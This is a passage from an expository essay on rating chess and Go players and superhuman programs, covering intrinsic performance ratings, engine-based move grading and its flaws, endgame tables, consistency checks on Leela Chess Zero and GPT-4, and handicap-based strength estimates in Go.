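The 2700 group has a predicted loss of 0.0572, which gives a rating of about 2690. A player with no loss would get 3571, which Regan and colleagues take as an estimate of the rating of perfect play. They support this estimate by arguing that if a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, the player scores 1%, so the opponent's rating can't be more than about 800 points higher. But nobody knows how often a 2800 player would draw such games, and a loss of zero only means agreeing with Rybka 3 at 13 plies.

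For the error bars, the model calculates the standard deviation of the average loss that would arise by chance if a player with the fitted $s$ and $c$ played the same positions again. The 95% interval extends two standard deviations on either side of the estimate. When Regan and colleagues tried the method on random subsets of the training data, the actual variation was up to 1.4 times as large as calculated, so they also give intervals widened by that factor. All intervals below are the wider ones.

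The method works well for large samples. Players in twenty of the strongest tournaments ever played, with 45,870 graded moves, had an average Elo rating of 2760 and an intrinsic rating of 2744, with an interval from 2722 to 2766. The two ratings can differ more in a single tournament. The players at Bilbao in 2010 had an average Elo rating of 2789 and an intrinsic rating of 2904, while those at the 2011 tournament in São Paulo and Bilbao had an average Elo rating of 2780 and an intrinsic rating of 2626.

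A rating based on one player's moves in one tournament has too wide an interval to be of much use. Regan and colleagues graded 31 players at the 2011 Canadian Open, most of whom made between 200 and 400 graded moves. One player, rated 2411, had a rating of 2260 when calculated from results in the event, but an intrinsic rating of 2715, with an interval from 2512 to 2919. Across the 31 players, intrinsic ratings had a standard deviation of 218 points, compared with 157 for ratings calculated from results in the event.

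Grading moves is no more precise than counting results when the players are evenly matched. The 2700 group's 7,032 moves give an interval of ±58 points. At about 30 graded moves per player per game, those moves are equivalent to about 230 games. The results of 230 games between equal players would give an interval of about ±46 points if there were no draws, and a narrower one if there were. Grading moves is more useful when one side wins every game, because it can still put an upper limit on the winner's rating.

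### Have chess ratings inflated?

The method can also be used to check whether players have improved over the decades, which results can't show. Elo ratings are only relative, so all of them could drift upwards without anyone playing better. Many chess players believed this had happened, because far more people now have high ratings. In 1981 nobody was rated 2700 or higher, but by about 2011, 45 players were.

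Regan and Haworth compared games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009. If ratings had inflated, players rated 2500 in the 1970s should have played better than players with the same rating thirty years later.

| Elo rating | IPR, 1976–1979 | IPR, 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2647 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2293 |

The older players did better at two levels and worse at the other two. The average difference is 11 points in their favour, well within the error. Today's 2700 players therefore seem to deserve their ratings.

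In a forum thread about *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* by Regan and Haworth, an amateur researcher estimated from a separate analysis that ratings had inflated by 5 points per decade. Regan replied that without error bars this figure might not differ from zero, and that both analyses contradict the common belief that ratings have inflated by 100 to 150 points since about 1980.

### The model in 2025

*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) presents the current version of the model, which has a third parameter, $h$, related to how deeply a player thinks. The engine now supplies evaluations at many search depths, so the model can allow for a move that looks good at first but turns out to be a trap. Regan trained the model on games played in person between 2010 and 2019, with groups at every 25 rating points from 1025 to 2825. Evaluators also use it to look for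 cheating by comparing a player's moves with those the model predicts for the player's rating.

Changing the reference engine has not changed the results much. Analysis with Rybka 3 gave the 1979 Montreal tournament an intrinsic rating of 2588. Analysis with Stockfish 11 gives 2575, plus or minus 50.

The model is less dependable at the top of the scale. Regan notes that the relationship between the parameters and Elo ratings becomes noisy below 1250 and above 2575. Regan also describes the model's predictions as good up to about 3100, but the training data stop at 2825, so anything higher relies on extrapolation. The noise at the top begins about 250 points below the best humans. Measuring a program stronger than any human therefore requires using the part of the scale with the least support.

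### Hard positions and easy ones

Critics of move grading often point out that anyone makes more mistakes in harder positions. *The quality of play at the Candidates*, a ChessBase article that grades players by their moves, acknowledges that those who prefer simple positions get better scores. A participant in the Lichess discussion *World champion comparison with centipawns* adds that average centipawn loss also depends on the opponent. Even top grandmasters lose many more centipawns per move against stronger grandmasters or engines.

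Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this with their measure of complexity. Another participant in the Lichess discussion tested that measure on fast games between expert players and found no significant correlation with the players' errors. Regan and Haworth's model corrects for it better, because it takes into account all the alternatives in each position and then compares players on the same reference positions.

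But Regan's own data show that the correction is incomplete. He graded the moves of players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship and sorted those moves by thinking time.

| Time spent on the move | Intrinsic performance rating |
|---|---|
| At most 10 seconds | 3235 ± 90 |
| At most 30 seconds | 2860 ± 75 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 1460 ± 85 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 1235 ± 170 |

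The same people seem to play better than any human in one set of positions and like club players in another. Long thought probably did not cause the bad moves, because people think longer when a position is difficult and move quickly when the right move is obvious. If the model fully accounted for difficulty, the four ratings would be much closer together.

Regan found an error in the other direction by sorting positions according to the model's expected loss for players. The same group was rated 2345 in positions with at least twice the usual expected loss, but only 1635 in those with at most half the usual loss. Average thinking times were almost the same, at 151 and 145 seconds. So people play better than the model predicts when the engine's evaluations suggest danger, and worse when a position looks safe. If the same is true of programs, one that chooses quiet positions once it is ahead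 could be rated too low.

Differences in difficulty matter more in a match between unequal sides than in a long tournament between similar players, where everyone faces a similar mix of easy and hard positions. The stronger side may keep setting the weaker one difficult problems, which lowers the weaker side's rating but earns the stronger side no direct credit. Regan acknowledges that the model may give too much weight to accuracy and too little to the challenge a player creates.

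### Rare disasters

Another objection is that results depend more on a player's worst moves than on the average. The programmer Tord Romstad made this point about chess engines in the forum thread *tactical play or positional play for chess engine*. Romstad thinks an engine whose evaluations are always wrong by 10 centipawns is better than one that is right 99.9% of the time and wrong by 300 centipawns otherwise, even though the second engine's average error is only 0.3 centipawns.

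Romstad was writing about an engine's evaluations, not its moves. A search compares huge numbers of positions and favours those it overrates, so an error in one position in a thousand can affect many decisions. This doesn't happen when an evaluator grades the moves of a finished game.

A participant in the Lichess discussion argued that someone who loses 5 centipawns on every move will score much better than someone who plays perfectly except for losing a pawn every twentieth move, even though both lose an average of 5 centipawns per move. This is plausible because a drawn position can stay drawn after many small slips, while losing a pawn often leads to defeat. The participant said the claim would be easy to test by altering an open-source engine, but gave no results.

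Regan and Haworth's model can describe the difference between these two players because it includes a parameter for avoiding bad moves. At Montreal in 1979, Anatoly Karpov had the better value of $s$ and Mikhail Tal the better value of $c$, which suggests that Karpov distinguished more finely between good moves and Tal made fewer large mistakes. But the intrinsic performance rating combines the parameters into a single expected average, and the logarithmic scaling makes big mistakes count for less. From an equal position, a loss of 5 centipawns has a scaled value of 0.049 and a loss of a whole pawn has 0.693. The steady player therefore averages 0.049 a move and the occasional blunderer 0.035, so the blunderer rates better on the scaled measure, although the Lichess participant would expect the steady player to win.

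This seldom causes trouble for human players, because those who make fewer small mistakes usually make fewer large ones too. Guid and Bratko's champions rank in a similar order on average loss and on blunders, although Petrosian moves from sixth on average loss to second on blunders. The pattern can fail for programs. KataGo lost to the ring-capturing adversary through one kind of mistake that an average over its ordinary games would not have revealed.

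An evaluator can use the whole distribution of a player's errors, rather than their average, to predict results. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes how Jean-Marc Alliot did this with more than two million positions from 26,000 games played by world champions. Alliot treated a game as a Markov process, in which the evaluation moves from one level to another with probabilities estimated from each player's past moves. Following the process to the end of the game gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. By this method, Magnus Carlsen would beat Vasily Smyslov, champion in the 1950s, by 57 to 43, a lead of about 49 Elo points. The method weights a large blunder by how often it changes the result. It assumes that players make the same kinds of mistakes against new opponents as against old ones.

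### Neural networks that estimate ratings

More recent methods don't use the reference engine. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) used 1.2 million games from Lichess, four fifths to train a neural network and the rest to test it. One part of the network processes each board position, and another combines the positions in sequence with the players' clock times. After every move the network estimates both players' ratings.

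The network's average error on the test games was 182 points, compared with 346 for guessing the average rating for everyone. Without the clock times its error was 239, so part of its accuracy came from how people used their time rather than from their moves. In the fastest games, the version without clock times did worse than guessing the average. An error of 182 points is still impressive for an estimate from one game, since a single result gives little information about a player's rating.

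The network badly underestimates very strong players. In one fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, it estimated their ratings as 1459 and 1460, close to the average of 1514 in the data. It had hardly any games with players this strong to learn from.

*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes a method that uses how people at different levels tend to play to sort players into rank groups, instead of estimating an exact rating. Given 15 random games from one group, the method identified the right group 87.5% of the time in Go and 81.5% of the time in chess. When all 15 games came from the same person, accuracy fell to 63.2% in Go and 60.4% in chess. Mixing many people's games averages out their individual habits, but an evaluator rating one player or program can't do that.

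Both methods learn what people of a given rating usually play, so they have no examples of play beyond the human range. A program that finds moves no human would consider doesn't fit any of the groups, and nothing in the training would lead a network to rate it above the strongest group. Regan and Haworth's formula can give a rating above 2800 to a player whose moves lose very little, but that rating is only as reliable as the reference engine.

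## Who can judge the moves of a player stronger than every judge?

Grading moves works well when the reference engine is much stronger than the player. Jean-Marc Alliot, who graded the world champions with Stockfish, assumed that the engine's moves were almost perfect, as Friedel notes. This is reasonable for Smyslov or Carlsen, but Stockfish is the strongest program in the world and has no stronger engine to grade it. If it grades its own moves at the same settings, its loss is zero by definition. If a weaker engine grades them, it will mark some moves as errors that are better than its own choices.

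### What a fallible reference engine does to the estimate

An invented example shows how the engine's mistakes affect a player's grade. Suppose every position has two sensible moves, one truly 1 point better than the other. The reference engine estimates this difference with a normally distributed error $\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of 1 point. It therefore picks the worse move in 16% of positions, and its own true loss averages 0.16 points a move.

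A perfect player always chooses the better move, but the engine still records a loss whenever it wrongly prefers the other one. On average this comes to

$$E[\max(0, -(1+\varepsilon))] = \varphi(1) - \Phi(-1) = 0.083$$

points a move, where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution. If a player chooses the worse move in a share $p$ of positions, and these mistakes are unrelated to the engine's, the measured loss is $0.083 + p$.

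| Player | True loss per move | Measured loss per move |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 0 | 0.083 |
| Wrong in 5% of positions | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| Wrong in 30% of positions | 0.300 | 0.383 |
| The reference engine, or someone who copies it | 0.159 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the engine's errors add the same amount to everyone's loss, so the differences between players are still correct. This seems to have happened when Crafty ranked the world champions. Because the rankings were similar at different search depths, Guid and Bratko thought a stronger engine probably would not change them much either. The example supports their view as long as the players' mistakes are unrelated to the engine's.

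The last row shows where the argument fails. The player who is wrong in 5% of positions is three times as accurate as the engine but gets a worse grade than the engine or its imitator. The distortion also matters more for stronger players. The engine's errors account for about a fifth of the weakest player's measured loss and all of the perfect player's.

### Agreement with an engine is not quality

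Some people ignore the engine's evaluations and count how often a player chooses the move it ranks first. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reports a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, South Korea's professional Go league, which found that 37.5% of Shin Jin-seo's moves matched AI's choices, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players in the study. Shin is the best player in the world, so the measure evidently partly reflects strength. But the figures don't mean that he finds the right move three times in eight, or that he is a third better than the average player in the study.

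The rate at which players' moves match an AI's choice depends heavily on which moves the researchers count. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of professionals' moves since 1950 matched KataGo's choice, but the researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game. Their percentage is therefore not comparable to Shin Jin-seo's, and it doesn't show that the average professional of the past seventy years was better than him.

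Even KataGo's network and KataGo's search often pick different moves. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, compared the network's favourite move before any search with the program's choice after a long search. They tested four networks on four games, from a famous game of 1846 to an amateur game of 2020. The two moves were the same in 53% to 64% of positions. With longer training, the rate rose or stayed the same in the three games between stronger players and fell slightly in the amateur game. With only about 200 positions per game, such small changes may be due to chance.

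A player can often choose different moves from an engine and still lose very few points. A player who matches the engine on 60% of moves but loses 2 points on each of the others loses an average of 0.8 points a move. One who matches it on only 30% but loses 0.2 points on each of the others loses an average of 0.14.

Agreement also reflects how players train. Shin Jin-seo spends most of his waking hours before a match studying KataGo's suggestions, and in Griffin's article many players say that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what AI suggests. A player who has memorised an opening from KataGo will match it there without judging the moves, and will repeat any mistakes the opening contains. This player is the imitator in the example above, whose measured loss is zero.

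### Three points at a lead of twenty

Even with a perfect reference engine, the evaluator of an agent that plays only to win would still have to decide whether an error means losing points or reducing the chance of winning.

| Lead before the move | Points lost | Win probability before and after | Win probability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50% to 27.4% | 22.6 percentage points |
| 20 | 3 | 99.997% to 99.97% | 0.03 percentage points |
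| 20 | 15 | 99.997% to 84.1% | 15.9 percentage points |
| 40 | 20 | 100% to 99.997% | 0.003 percentage points |

Losing 3 points lowers a player's win probability more than 700 times as much in an even game as it does when the player leads by 20. The effect also depends on the stage of the game. In an example from Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a one-point mistake reduces the win probability by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 late in it.

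If the evaluator grades by points lost, an agent that gives up points to make a win more certain looks worse than it is. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen noticed this while looking for people who secretly used AI in online games. In one game, Black lost an average of only 0.16 points a move until move 61, compared with about 0.65 for each player in a game between two strong players who probably had no AI help. By move 61, Black's estimated chance of winning had reached 98%. Black's moves then became noticeably less efficient, as expected of a program that maximises its chance of winning.

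If the program in the first game had lost 0.16 points per move over 30 moves and then 0.9 points per move over 70 slack moves, its average loss would have been 0.68 points. That is slightly worse than the strong humans' average, even though the program was far more accurate while the game was still open. Nobody proved that Black was using a program, but the pattern is common enough that Egri-Nagy and Törmänen treat it as a warning sign.

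If the evaluator grades by win probability, large errors in decided games don't show up, as in the last row of the table. This grading can also put the blame on the wrong move. In a game with a high handicap, the weaker player may lose points steadily for a hundred moves while the estimated chance of winning stays above 90%. That chance then collapses when the lead runs out. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a fall from 30 points ahead to 10 ahead lowers the win probability by only 2.3 percentage points, but a fall from 10 ahead to 10 behind lowers it by 95. Someone reading the win probabilities would look for a blunder near the end and find only one more small mistake.

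### Three remedies

One remedy is to grade only balanced positions. Guid and Bratko left out positions more than two pawns from equality, and in Go an evaluator could stop grading once the win probability passes 98%. This removes most slack moves but also a lot of data. In the game just described, it would leave only about 30 of Black's moves. A stronger agent reaches a winning position sooner, so fewer of its moves remain to grade.

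A cut-off also fails to exclude moves that trade points for safety before the game is decided. In the earlier example of the quiet move and the invasion, both moves left the win probability below 98%. The evaluator would keep the position and record the quiet move as a 12-point error, even though it was the right move for an agent that only needs to win.

Another remedy is to count losses for less when the lead is large, as the Regan–Haworth model does with its logarithmic scale, but it is hard to choose how much less. Regan and Haworth based their scale on human behaviour, and people still care somewhat about a pawn when they are winning. AlphaGo's objective gave no value to extra points and KataGo's gives them a small value, so the same discount can't be right for people and both programs.

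A threshold on the win probability is a cruder kind of rescaling. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a study of human chess, counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points. In the Go example, a move would have to lose 1.3 points to count as a blunder in an even game, but 13.6 points if the player was leading by 20.

The best option is to report both the points and the win probability that an agent loses, and to separate the moves made before the game was decided from those made afterwards. An agent that loses many points but hardly any win probability is probably playing slack moves, while one that loses a lot of both is making mistakes. No grading method can use games in which the agent wasn't trying to keep points to work out how many it would have lost if it had been trying.

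### Positions with a known answer

In some positions, a computer can work out perfect play, so the evaluator doesn't need a stronger player. Husna and Müller used this to test KataGo on Go endgames. They started from 22 puzzles by the mathematicians Berlekamp and Wolfe, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. An exact solver splits the board into areas separated by safe stones, analyses each area on its own and combines the results.

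KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58.2% of the original puzzles without search and in 73.6% with 100 playouts. With 100 playouts, it also chose a correct move in 98.3% of 126 easier positions, made by letting the solver play out some of the puzzles. When KataGo played matches against the solver from these easier positions, with 500 playouts a move, it kept the win in 90.8%. The match figure is probably lower because a single mistake loses the game. An accuracy of 98.3% on each of six moves would give a success rate of about 90%.

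More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 playouts to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 playouts. In another it found a winning move with a small search and switched to a losing one with a larger search. A program with more thinking time may therefore not be a reliable judge of the same program with less.

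The solver also made it possible to check whether KataGo plays the most valuable move, the one that improves the position more than any other, in positions where other moves also win. In 345 such positions from another set, KataGo with 100 playouts always kept the best result but played the most valuable move only 73.8% of the time. Husna and Müller think KataGo mainly looks for any win and has not learned the small differences in value between moves.

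Berlekamp and Wolfe designed the puzzles to be hard, with many small areas of nearly equal value and a final margin of half a point, so a tiny error changes the winner. In a game that KataGo leads by 10 points, the same error would not change the winner. The results prove that KataGo is not perfect, even when very few points are still at stake, but they don't show how often it errs in ordinary games.

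Experts had been too optimistic about strong programs before. People assumed that Marvin and Softwari, which played the African board game awari, were almost perfect. In 2002 John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game, and their database showed that the programs had played a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

### Endgame tables in chess

Chess has the same kind of exact answer for every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers start from finished positions and work backwards, recording for each earlier position whether White wins, Black wins or the game is drawn with perfect play. The resulting endgame tables cover all positions with up to six pieces, including kings and pawns, and some cover seven.

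Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used the six-piece tables to grade human moves. They defined a blunder as any move that worsens the result with perfect play, such as one that turns a win into a draw. They chose tables over engines because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, which leaves it unclear whether the lower-rated move is an error. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 from games between the world's strongest players. They left out lost positions, where a blunder is impossible.

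They measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential $\beta$, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Someone who moved at random would blunder with probability $\beta$. Real players are more likely to choose good moves, and a simple formula with a single parameter $c$ fits them surprisingly well:

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}.$$

The parameter $c$ is how many times more likely the player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the strongest players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6.3% for the amateurs and 1.0% for the strongest players. When nine tenths are blunders, the rates are 37.5% and 8.3%. An evaluator could fit $c$ to a program's moves in the same way. A perfect player would have an infinite $c$, so the scale doesn't require a stronger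 engine.

A position's difficulty affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. The amateurs' blunder rate rose more when the blunder potential increased by 0.2 than when their rating fell by 600 points. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a few common positions, higher-rated amateurs blundered more than lower-rated ones. A test that uses only a handful of positions could therefore rank players in the wrong order.

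Endgame tables are well suited to judging an agent that plays only to win, because they grade a slow win the same as a quick one and count a move as a mistake only if it changes the result. Like other ways of grading moves, they give no credit for setting the opponent difficult problems. Two moves that both lead to a draw with perfect play are graded as equal, even if most opponents would make a mistake after one of them.

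Strong programs still make mistakes that the tables reveal. Rejwana Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and found that more training and deeper search both helped. But even the strongest network with a deep search got some difficult five-piece endgames wrong. These results are evidence only about endgames, because a program could play every six-piece position perfectly and still make serious mistakes earlier, with thirty pieces on the board.

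### Grading a program with its successor

For whole games, the usual substitute is a later engine. KataGo can grade AlphaGo's moves from 2016, as it did for the Lee Sedol match, and a future program will be able to grade KataGo's. This method can't grade the strongest program at any given time until someone builds a stronger one.

Evaluators can get part of the way by giving the same program more time. KataGo Books, which publishes opening analysis for small boards, describes a line on the 7 by 7 board that KataGo misjudges in live analysis. The much longer computation behind the book caught this and several other errors. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen made a general measure out of the same idea. If $p$ is the network's distribution over moves before search and $\pi$ the distribution afterwards, the gap between them is

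$$D(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a p(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

which is zero if the search changes nothing. They calculated it for one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs, using 100,000 playouts. The stronger of two KataGo networks had a smaller gap on average, although its largest gaps were more extreme. An evaluator can calculate this without any other program, but it only detects errors that more search corrects. The ring-capturing attack on KataGo, for example, still worked against very long searches.

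Changing the reference engine can also help separate a player's errors from the engine's. In the example with two moves per position, suppose a new engine has half the old one's error and makes unrelated mistakes. The perfect player's measured loss then falls from 0.083 to 0.004, while the old engine's own measured loss rises from zero to 0.163, close to its true value. So if an agent's measured loss keeps falling as the reference engines improve, engine error probably caused much of it. If the loss rises, the agent shared the earlier engine's mistakes.

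The comparison works less well when the new engine comes from the same family as the old one. If both learned from self-play with similar networks, the agent and its judge may be wrong about the same positions.

### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

An evaluator can sometimes show that a program is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses related questions whose true answers must satisfy a known rule. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the program's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

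Leela Chess Zero was tested with four rules. If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation. Playing the program's recommended move shouldn't change it either, because the evaluation already assumes good play. Swapping the two colours gives an equivalent position, and so does rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation and gave a number between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win.

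| Check | Positions tested | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

These differences put a lower limit on the program's error. If two equivalent positions have evaluations $a$ and $b$ and the true value is $v$, then

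$$|a - v| + |b - v| \ge |a - b|,$$

so at least one evaluation is wrong by half the difference or more. A difference of 0.5 therefore means an error of at least 0.25, or 12.5 percentage points of expected score. Some of the failures would lose games. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate. After that move its estimate fell to zero.

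Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random selection of positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest differences. Stockfish also failed some of the checks. They conclude that a stronger program is not necessarily more consistent, so an evaluator can't convert the failure rate into a rating.

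Passing the checks proves very little, because a program that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four. KataGo's evaluations can also be consistent and wrong for a long time, as they were in its games against the ring-capturing adversary. Comparing successive evaluations would reveal the error at the end, but only after someone had found a way to reach such a position.

The same method works for questions outside chess. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the probability of future events and of their opposites. In 10.9% of cases, the two probabilities added up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100%. When the researchers told the model to consider each question together with its opposite, these failures fell to 2.9%. But failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures on a test of conditional probabilities rose from 58.8%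 to 68.6%. If developers train a model to pass one check, passing it may no longer be good evidence about the model's other answers.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues' study shows what evaluators can learn when the judge is much stronger than the players. They graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations with KataGo and calculated

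$$\text{DQI} = 100\% - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move}).$$

A player whose moves always kept the same win rate as KataGo's would score 100% on this Decision Quality Index. The average score changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victories and the public release of strong programs.

They also separated familiar moves from new ones. A move counted as new if it made the game's sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in the collection. After AI arrived, familiar moves improved by 0.60 percentage points on average and new moves by 1.11. New moves had been 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

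A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an average gain of 0.60 percentage points per move comes to 18 percentage points of win probability by move 60, if the gains add up. KataGo estimates this probability based on games against itself. The advantage would raise a human player's chance of beating another human by less, because both would still make many mistakes after move 60.

Memorising KataGo's moves doesn't alone explain the improvement. It remained when Shin and colleagues left out every move that matched KataGo's choice, and when they looked only at replies to moves KataGo would not have played. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game had left known sequences. These tests don't rule out subtler imitation. Players who study with KataGo may learn its general preferences, including any mistaken ones, and their moves would then score better in KataGo's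 evaluation, even moves they had never seen it play.

The index is good evidence that professionals now open the game better by KataGo's standards, but much weaker evidence of how far behind KataGo they still are. The published curves show each year's difference from 1950, not the distance to 100%. They leave out everything after move 60, including the middle game, where players can no longer rely on memorised sequences. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* says the improvement may not be enough to beat the best programs consistently.

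Even an index for whole games would not measure the gap in points. Once a player's chance of winning has fallen to 3%, a further mistake can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, whether the mistake gives up one point or fifty. A professional who loses to KataGo by 10 points and one who loses by 40 could therefore lose the same total win probability.

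## How does a handicap turn superiority in Go into a measurement?

Handicap games avoid this problem by giving the weaker side an advantage at the start. If a player loses every even game against a program, an evaluator can keep raising the handicap until the player wins half of the games. That handicap measures the gap in stones or points instead of win rates. Even a program that maximises only its chance of winning has to compete for points in these games, because it must make up the whole handicap to win.

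Go players have used handicaps this way for centuries. *Go-Go-Go* (2026), a proposal for a version of Go without turns, notes that a difference in rank is therefore roughly the number of stones the stronger player must give to make the game even, and that a difference in rank has no such precise meaning in chess.

### What a stone is worth

Fair komi, $k$, is the komi that would make the game a tie with perfect play, probably about 7 points on a full-size board. Black is therefore ahead by $k$ on the board before the first move. If Black passes, White has the first move and is ahead by $k$ instead. Black loses $2k$ by passing, so one move at the start of the game is worth twice fair komi, or about 14 points.

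In a game with $n$ handicap stones, Black has $n$ stones on the board, White moves next, and White gets no komi, or only half a point to prevent a tie. The first stone is just Black's normal opening move, which leaves Black ahead by $k$. Each further stone has the same effect as a pass by White and adds $2k$. Black's starting lead is

$$H_n = k + 2k(n-1) = 2k\left(n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The traditional one-stone handicap therefore only removes komi and is worth half a move. Two stones are worth one and a half moves, and nine stones are worth eight and a half.

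Nordic Go Dojo gives the same derivation and tests it by finding the komi at which KataGo evaluates each handicap position as even.

| Handicap stones | Value in moves | Value if fair komi is 7 | Value according to KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 21 points | 21.5 points |
| 3 | 2.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 49 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 77 | 79.5 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 91 | 92 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 105 | 108 |
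| 9 | 8.5 | 119 | 122.5 |

The two columns never differ by more than 3.5 points, but the largest handicaps are uncertain. Without komi, KataGo estimated Black's lead with nine stones at 110.7 points, yet it still favored Black when White received 110. A comment on the page cites a 1969 textbook that put nine stones at about 140 points, based on games between professionals.

Because the first stone counts for only half a move, handicaps add up in points but not in stones. Suppose A wins half of the games when giving B one stone, and B wins half when giving C one stone. Each gap is 7 points, so A is 14 points better than C. But a two-stone handicap would give C 21 points, and A would lose more than half of the games.

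An evaluator can adjust a handicap more finely with komi, which gives the weaker side extra points, than with stones, which are worth about 14 points each. Komi also leaves the board empty, so the opening stays normal. It can change by a single point, but under Chinese rules the useful step is two, because the players divide 361 intersections and the difference between their totals is almost always odd. A komi of 5.5 therefore produces the same winner as one of 6.5 in nearly every game.

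The two scales don't always agree. In the *SAI* experiments on the 9 by 9 board, the strong networks played White and were about even with the weakest opponent at a komi of 0.5. When Black also received a second stone, White needed a komi of 10.5 to make the games even again. That stone was worth about 10 points in practice, although SAI's estimate of fair komi, 7, implies 14. The derivation assumes that both players make full use of an extra stone, which a weaker player may not do.

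### A model of the threshold

moha, in *Strength as error distribution*, a forum thread from 2019 and 2020, describes a player by the total number of points they lose in a game. This total has an average and varies from game to game. Let $D$ be the average number of points by which the weaker player's total exceeds the stronger player's, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. A weaker player who starts $H$ points ahead wins if the difference turns out smaller than $H$. If it follows a normal distribution, the probability is

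$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{H - D}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the gap is 25 points and the standard deviation is 12, a weaker player with a starting lead of 18.5 points wins with probability $\Phi(-6.5/12) = \Phi(-0.54)$, or about 29%. The weaker player's chance of winning is 2% in an even game, 39% with two stones and 80% with three, so the threshold lies between two and three stones.

When $H = D$, the probability is 50% for any $\sigma$, so the threshold handicap depends only on the gap in points. The win rate in even games also depends on how consistent the players are. moha illustrates this with three players who lose 100, 110 and 115 points a game on average, with standard deviations of 10, 15 and 30. In even games the best player beats the second 71% of the time but the third only 68% of the time, because the third player's results vary more. The threshold handicaps would be 10 and 15 points,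 which correctly ranks the second player above the third.

Games near the threshold are also the most informative. If the gap is 40 points and $\sigma$ is 12, the weaker player wins about one in 2,300 even games, and one game at the threshold handicap provides as much information about the gap as roughly 115 even games. The standard error of the estimate after $n$ games near the threshold is about $1.25\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.5 points after 100 games and nearly 9 points after three.

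A win rate at a single handicap isn't enough to find $D$ unless the evaluator already knows $\sigma$. A 29% win rate with an 18.5-point start fits a gap of 25 points if $\sigma$ is 12, but a gap of 29 if $\sigma$ is 20. Results at two handicaps solve this. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the two win rates. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{H_2 - H_1}{z_2 - z_1}, \qquad D = H_1 - \sigma z_1.$$

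Suppose the weaker player wins 29 of 100 games with an 18.5-point start and 80 of 100 with a 35-point start. The $z$ values are −0.55 and 0.84, so $\sigma$ is 11.8 and $D$ is 25.0.

With more than two handicaps, the evaluator can fit a straight line to the $z$ values. Morandin and colleagues tested SAI's strong networks at five levels of extra komi, so their results can be used to check the model. The table shows how often two of the weaker networks won, next to the win rates from a fitted line.

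| Extra points for the weaker network | Closest opponent: won | Model | Weakest opponent: won | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 26% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 48% | 51% | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | 76% | 76% | 16% | 22% |
| 6 | 92% | 91% | 36% | 47% |
| 8 | 98% | 98% | 84% | 73% |

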